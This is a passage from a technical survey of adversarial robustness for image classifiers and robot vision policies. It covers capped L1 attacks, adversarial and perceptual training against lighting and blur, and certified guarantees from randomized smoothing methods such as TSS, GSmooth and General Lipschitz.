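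In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the total change to an image (the L1 norm), with and without a cap on the change to any single pixel value. They measured distortion with LPIPS, using 766 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and compared the results in two ways. The first compares the median LPIPS over all successful attacks with and without the cap. The second uses only the pictures on which the attack succeeded both times, computes the change in LPIPS for each, and reports the median change.

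| Attack and cap | Success without and with cap | Difference between medians | Median change, same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, 4/255 | 89.4%, 85.5% | −0.0106 | −0.0105 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.6%, 83.7% | −0.0025 | −0.0019 |
| FMN-L1, 8/255 | 90.1%, 88.6% | −0.0016 | −0.0012 |

The cap lowered LPIPS in both comparisons, so the improvement did not come only from losing the hardest pictures. For SLIDE and FMN-L1, however, the drop is about 30% larger in the simple comparison. The change in pictures may not explain all of that gap, because a difference between medians generally isn't the median of the differences. The success rates here were within four percentage points of each other. The simple comparison could be much more misleading if one attack succeeded on 60% of pictures and the other on 90%.

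Even a careful curve depends on how well each attack searches. On a vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only removes options, so a perfect search could never do better with one. Shirian and colleagues attribute the rise to imperfect search. A small gap between two curves may therefore reflect the number of steps or restarts, so a fair comparison gives each attack similar computation.

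Shirian and colleagues claim only a lower measured distance and do not call the perturbations invisible. All the median LPIPS values behind the table are below 0.02, and a further reduction at that level may not be visible. Testing this would require showing people pictures from several points on each curve. To test whether the change is unnoticeable, viewers should see each picture beside its original. To test whether it looks natural, they should see the picture without its original, mixed in with unaltered pictures. To test whether the content is still recognisable, they should label it, choosing from labels as specific as the classifier's.

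The viewers should also see pictures with a similar but harmless alteration, such as random relighting or an ordinary blur of the same strength. Otherwise, their objections may have little to do with the attack. For the latent attack, encoding and decoding a picture without attacking it gave an LPIPS of 0.118, half that of the finished attack. Showing viewers these unattacked pictures would have revealed how much of their suspicion came from the image generator.

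## Training and certifying classifiers against light and blur

Training on altered pictures usually makes a network more accurate on pictures with similar changes, as happened with the illumination masks and random shadows described earlier. The trainer has to choose which changes to include, and whether to draw them at random or search for harmful ones. This training can't rule out attacks that the trainer didn't try. For a few simple changes, including brightness shifts and Gaussian blur, researchers can guarantee, with high probability, that no change within a stated range will alter the label.

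### Random changes or worst-case changes

Augmentation adds randomly altered copies of pictures to the training data. It takes little computation, but a random change is seldom the most harmful one for a given picture. In generalized adversarial training (GAT), Hsiung and colleagues instead alter pictures with their composite attack, which combines five everyday changes (hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast) with L-infinity noise and takes seven gradient steps for each. Training from scratch this way was unstable, so they started from networks already adversarially trained against noise. The ImageNet version took about three days to train on 64 graphics processors.

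One experiment tested how much the search contributes by continuing the adversarial training of a noise-resistant network on CIFAR-10 pictures that had been randomly altered in advance. The table gives accuracy under the composite attack.

| Training | Unaltered | Five everyday changes | The same five plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, against noise (TRADES) | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| The same, continued on random changes | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
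| GAT | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

Training on random changes gave about two thirds of GAT's improvement under the everyday changes, but less than half once the attack included noise. The benefit of the search may be slightly smaller than the table shows, because GAT made new pictures throughout training while the random version reused one fixed set.

On ImageNet, GAT's network labelled 60.0% of unaltered pictures correctly, 57.7% under the brightness attack and 58.1% under the contrast attack. It lost 3.9% and 3.3% of its correct answers under the two attacks, far less than the network trained against noise alone. But the ordinary ResNet-50 was still the most accurate of the three under both attacks, so ordinary training would be better for someone who expected only brightness or contrast attacks.

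GAT is more useful when the attacker combines changes. Its accuracy was 38.9% under all five everyday changes together, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary network and 9.0% for the noise-trained one. It helped much less against brightness, contrast and noise together, where its accuracy was 18.4% and the noise-trained network's was 16.2%.

GAT's gains come with weaker resistance to noise. Under 20 steps of PGD, GAT's ImageNet network kept 25.2% accuracy, while the noise-trained network kept 33.5%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, they kept 20.9% and 28.9%. On photographs of house numbers, GAT's accuracy was only slightly lower under PGD (51.2% against 53.3%) but clearly lower under AutoAttack (36.9% against 44.2%).

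All these tests used the same six changes, in the same ranges, as the training. They show that a network can learn to resist changes it was trained on, but not whether it would also resist a curved tone change or a blur.

### Limiting the attack by perceptual distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduces perceptual adversarial training, which keeps the usual adversarial training objective but limits the LPIPS distance between the altered image and the original instead of an Lp norm. It does this without listing specific types of image change.

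Within this limit, the attack can make any change to the image, such as adding noise, a tint or a shadow. The LPIPS features can come from the classifier being trained or from a separate network, such as AlexNet.

Hsiung and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 against their everyday changes, which neither version had been specifically trained on. The table gives the share of each network's correct answers that the attack turned into errors. The last column instead gives accuracy under 20-step noise.

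| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Lost to brightness | Lost to contrast | Lost to hue | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, against noise | 87.0% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 19.3% | 53.5% |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 12.6% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 41.2% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 17.2% | 10.0% | 27.7% | 41.9% |
| GAT | 82.3% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 42.7% |

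Perceptual training gave resistance to noise without using an L-infinity limit. Although it defines similarity broadly, it did no better than training on noise against changes in brightness and hue, and only the version with its own features did better on contrast. One possible reason is that the inner search mostly returns finer patterns, as it may in L-infinity training. The perceptual limit may also be too tight to include a brightness shift of 0.2 or a large rotation of hue.

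### Learning a change from photographs

A trainer may have pictures of haze or dirt on a lens but no formula for them. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses unlabelled pictures to train a second network to learn how a natural variation alters a scene, then trains the classifier on that network's output.

One test in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) used CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic sign images sorted by type and severity of variation. The second network learned from signs at severity levels 0 and 2, so it saw only mild variation. The resulting classifiers beat the baselines by a wider margin as severity increased, even though only the baselines had labelled pictures from level 2. Robey also reuses such networks on new datasets, which would avoid the need to collect hazy or snowy pictures for every task.

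The severity levels in CURE-TSR are fixed in advance, so the traffic-sign result covers bad conditions but not an attacker. An attacker could also choose a kind of light that is missing from the collected pictures.

### Robots that stopped using colour

A network can also become robust by ignoring information it needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found this in policies for robot arms, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies are not classifiers, but they are trained with the same kind of augmentation.

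In simulation, a search over a spotlight's colour, intensity, height and beam angle found settings that cut the success rate of a policy called SmolVLA from 81.2% to 0% on one suite of tasks. Random spotlights lowered it to 15.4%, so the policy was fragile even without an attacker. A version trained on images with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness succeeded 78.8% of the time under the spotlight found by the search, almost as often as in normal light.

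When the camera images were converted to greyscale, the original policy failed every time, while the augmented one succeeded 80.1% of the time, as often as it did in colour. Colour was unnecessary for these tasks because the robot could identify the objects by shape and position.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested a task that did depend on colour, in which a real robot arm had to choose between a red ball and a blue one of the same shape. In normal light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the augmented version in 48.8% (39 trials). The augmented version took the wrong ball in 37 of its 41 failures, so its choice of ball was about as accurate as a coin toss.

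The augmentation had rotated hues by up to half a turn, so a red ball could look blue during training. When the researchers left the hue alone and kept the other changes, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Evidence from a second policy, π0.5, is weaker. It already confused the colours without augmentation, and its success rate fell only from 47.5% to 40.0% when augmentation was added, a difference that could be chance.

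GAT rotates hues over the same range, so a classifier trained with it could learn to ignore colour too. Testing the classifier on greyscale pictures, and on classes that differ mainly in colour, would be an easy way to check.

### A guarantee from many blurred copies

A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives a picture the same label under every change in a stated range. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that get both the correct label and a certificate. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) obtains certificates through transformation-specific smoothing, which makes many copies of the picture, gives each a random amount of blur or brightness, classifies them all with one network and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a limited change to the picture can't alter the result.

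Gaussian blur suits this method because two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. As described earlier, a blur of width σ multiplies a wave of frequency f by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$. When two blurs are applied, the exponents add, and so the squared widths add. Blurs 3 and 4 pixels wide make one that is 5 pixels wide, since 9 + 16 = 25. If the attacker applies a blur of squared width a and the classifier then adds a random squared width E, the network receives the original picture with a blur of squared width a + E. The attack therefore only shifts the range of blurs on which the network votes.

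Suppose the classifier draws E from an exponential distribution with mean m, so that mild blurs are the most common. Before the attack, the total blur t has the density $e^{-t/m}/m$. After it, blurs below a never occur, and every stronger blur is $e^{a/m}$ times as likely as before. If the network gave the correct label to a share p of the copies, its errors had a total probability of 1 − p, which the attack can raise to at most $e^{a/m}(1-p)$. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this stays below one half, which means

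$$a < m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

With m = 10 and 99% of the votes, the label stays the same for any blur up to a squared width of 39.1, or about 6.3 pixels wide. With 90% of the votes, the limit is 16.1, or about 4 pixels. The argument depends only on the label's share of the network's votes, so it works for a network of any size.

Nobody can compute p exactly, because there are infinitely many possible blurs. Li and colleagues classify 100,000 copies and use the results to estimate a lower bound on p, which is too high at most 0.1% of the time. The guarantee therefore very likely holds for a given picture, but it isn't strictly a proof.

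They tested three values of m on ImageNet, for all blurs up to a squared width of 36. The second column comes from the formula above.

| Average squared width of the random blur | Votes needed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

With weak random blur, the vote must be nearly unanimous, and it isn't for any picture. With strong random blur, fewer votes are needed, but more of the copies are hard to recognise. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the same pictures correctly when they were sharp, about 15 percentage points more than the smoothed network at its best setting. Under blur attacks in the same range, the ordinary network's accuracy was 8.2% and the smoothed network's was 52.6%. The smoothed network's true robust accuracy on these 500 pictures is therefore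 between the guaranteed 51.6% and the 52.6% measured under attack, an unusually narrow gap.

Brightness shifts also add together. If the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the label is safe for shifts up to $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where p is the label's share of the votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.4, 84.1% of the votes is enough to cover every shift from −0.4 to 0.4. This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for blur, and TSS certified 70.0% of the pictures.

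Combinations of changes are harder to certify. If an attacker lowers the contrast and the classifier then adds a random shift, the shift is large compared with the flattened picture, so the effects of the two operations don't simply add. Li and colleagues accounted for this with an extra step and certified 61.4% for brightness and contrast changes of up to 40% each. They certified 32.8% for blur, brightness, contrast and movement of the picture together, in narrower ranges.

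### Blurs that do not add, and more combinations

Other blurs lack this property. Applying two motion blurs that each average three pixels equally produces the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which no single motion blur with equal weights can produce. Two defocus disks don't combine into a larger disk either.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle such cases by training a network to imitate the blur. It has the form

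$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big),$$

where θ is the strength of the blur, $F_1$ and $F_2$ turn the strength and the picture into lists of numbers, and H turns their sum back into a picture. Inside the network, strength and picture are simply added, so most of the earlier argument applies. Extra random noise at that point covers the part of the blur that doesn't behave additively. The certified range then has to shrink slightly, because the imitation is not perfect.

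On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues' method, GSmooth, certified 44.6% of pictures for zoom blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur, the first such guarantees for these blurs. The defocus result is less impressive given that an ordinary network kept 16.6% accuracy under attack in the same range. On CIFAR-100, the certified accuracy for defocus blur was only 13.1%. For Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 67.4% of pictures, compared with 63.6% for TSS.

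Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, estimate how quickly a smoothed classifier's score for the correct label can fall as a change to the image gets stronger. They add up the largest possible drop along a path from no change to the full change. If the score stays above one half, the classifier keeps the correct label along the whole path. The method works for any type of change where applying two in a row equals a single change of the same type, including gamma correction and many combinations of changes.

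They compared the three methods on 500 ImageNet pictures, with the same range for each method.

| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast factor | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% |
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| Gamma, lightening | 0.5 to 1 | 66% | – | – |
| Gamma, darkening | 1 to 2 | 66% | – | – |
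| Contrast and brightness | As above | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Brightness and position | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% | – |

With 500 pictures, each figure could be off by about four points, so the three methods are practically tied on brightness and contrast. General Lipschitz is clearly ahead only when the picture also moves. The zero for GSmooth on blur probably reflects how the comparison set up the method, because Korzh and colleagues report the same zero on CIFAR-10, where Hao and colleagues had certified 67.4%. The blur rows of different papers are also not comparable, because Li and colleagues' own ImageNet result covers squared widths up to 36.

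Korzh and colleagues compute their bounds numerically, from random samples and interpolation. They find that the resulting errors are small, but these add to the uncertainty in the vote. The method also works poorly when several changes are combined over wide ranges. With contrast between 0.8 and 1.2, brightness shifts of up to 0.2 and movements of up to 15 pixels, it certified only 6% of pictures, because the network often gave the correct label to fewer than half of the random copies.

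### Changes outside the guarantee

The brightness guarantee in TSS leaves out clipping, so it does not cover the clipped picture that an ordinary image file would hold after a large shift. Leaving out clipping also affects the comparison with undefended networks. Li and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network kept only 18.4% accuracy under shifts of up to 0.4, while Hsiung and colleagues' kept 69.2% under clipped shifts of up to 0.2. The wider range must explain some of this gap, but unclipped shifts also produce pixel values as high as 1.4, which no photograph contains. Part of the improvement from 18.4% to 70.0% may therefore be on pictures that no camera would produce.

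None of the three sets of experiments covers uneven light. In principle, the method could handle a bias field like the one on the chest X-rays by replacing the random blur with a random field, since applying two fields in a row adds their logarithms. The guarantee would hold only for fields made from the chosen smooth patterns, so it would not cover a shadow with a sharp edge. The network would also have to recognise pictures under random mixtures of all the patterns.

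Free-form tone curves are harder still. Applying two gamma corrections in a row gives another gamma correction, but applying two curves of 64 straight pieces usually gives a curve with more pieces, which is outside the original family. The 66% result for gamma therefore offers no protection against Huang and colleagues' lightness attack.

An attacker can also take a picture outside the guarantee by adding noise to a certified change. Li and colleagues certify rotation, brightness and noise together, with a certified accuracy of 26.6% on ImageNet, but only for noise with a Euclidean length of up to 0.05. Guo and colleagues used white-box noise about forty times as long against ResNet-50.

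Accuracy doesn't always fall sharply outside the certified range. When Li and colleagues widened the brightness range from 0.4 to 0.5, accuracy stayed at about 70%. Under the strongest common corruptions, their network trained for blur, brightness, contrast and movement classified 67.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 65.6% for AugMix and 53.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet it scored 21.9%, between the ordinary network's 18.3% and AugMix's 25.7%. In Hao and colleagues' tests, GSmooth was more accurate than AugMix under Gaussian blur (76.0% against 67.4%) but less accurate under changed brightness (72.1% against 82.4%), so a certified classifier isn't always more accurate under common corruptions.

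Some certified ranges are also wider than they need to be. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels across, TSS certified 63.6% of pictures for blurs up to 4 pixels wide. A 4-pixel blur reduces a wave that repeats three times across the picture to about 6% of its height and removes nearly all finer detail, so people may well be unable to name the object. Since stronger smoothing lowers accuracy on sharp pictures, it would make sense to first measure how much blur viewers can tolerate and certify only up to that point.
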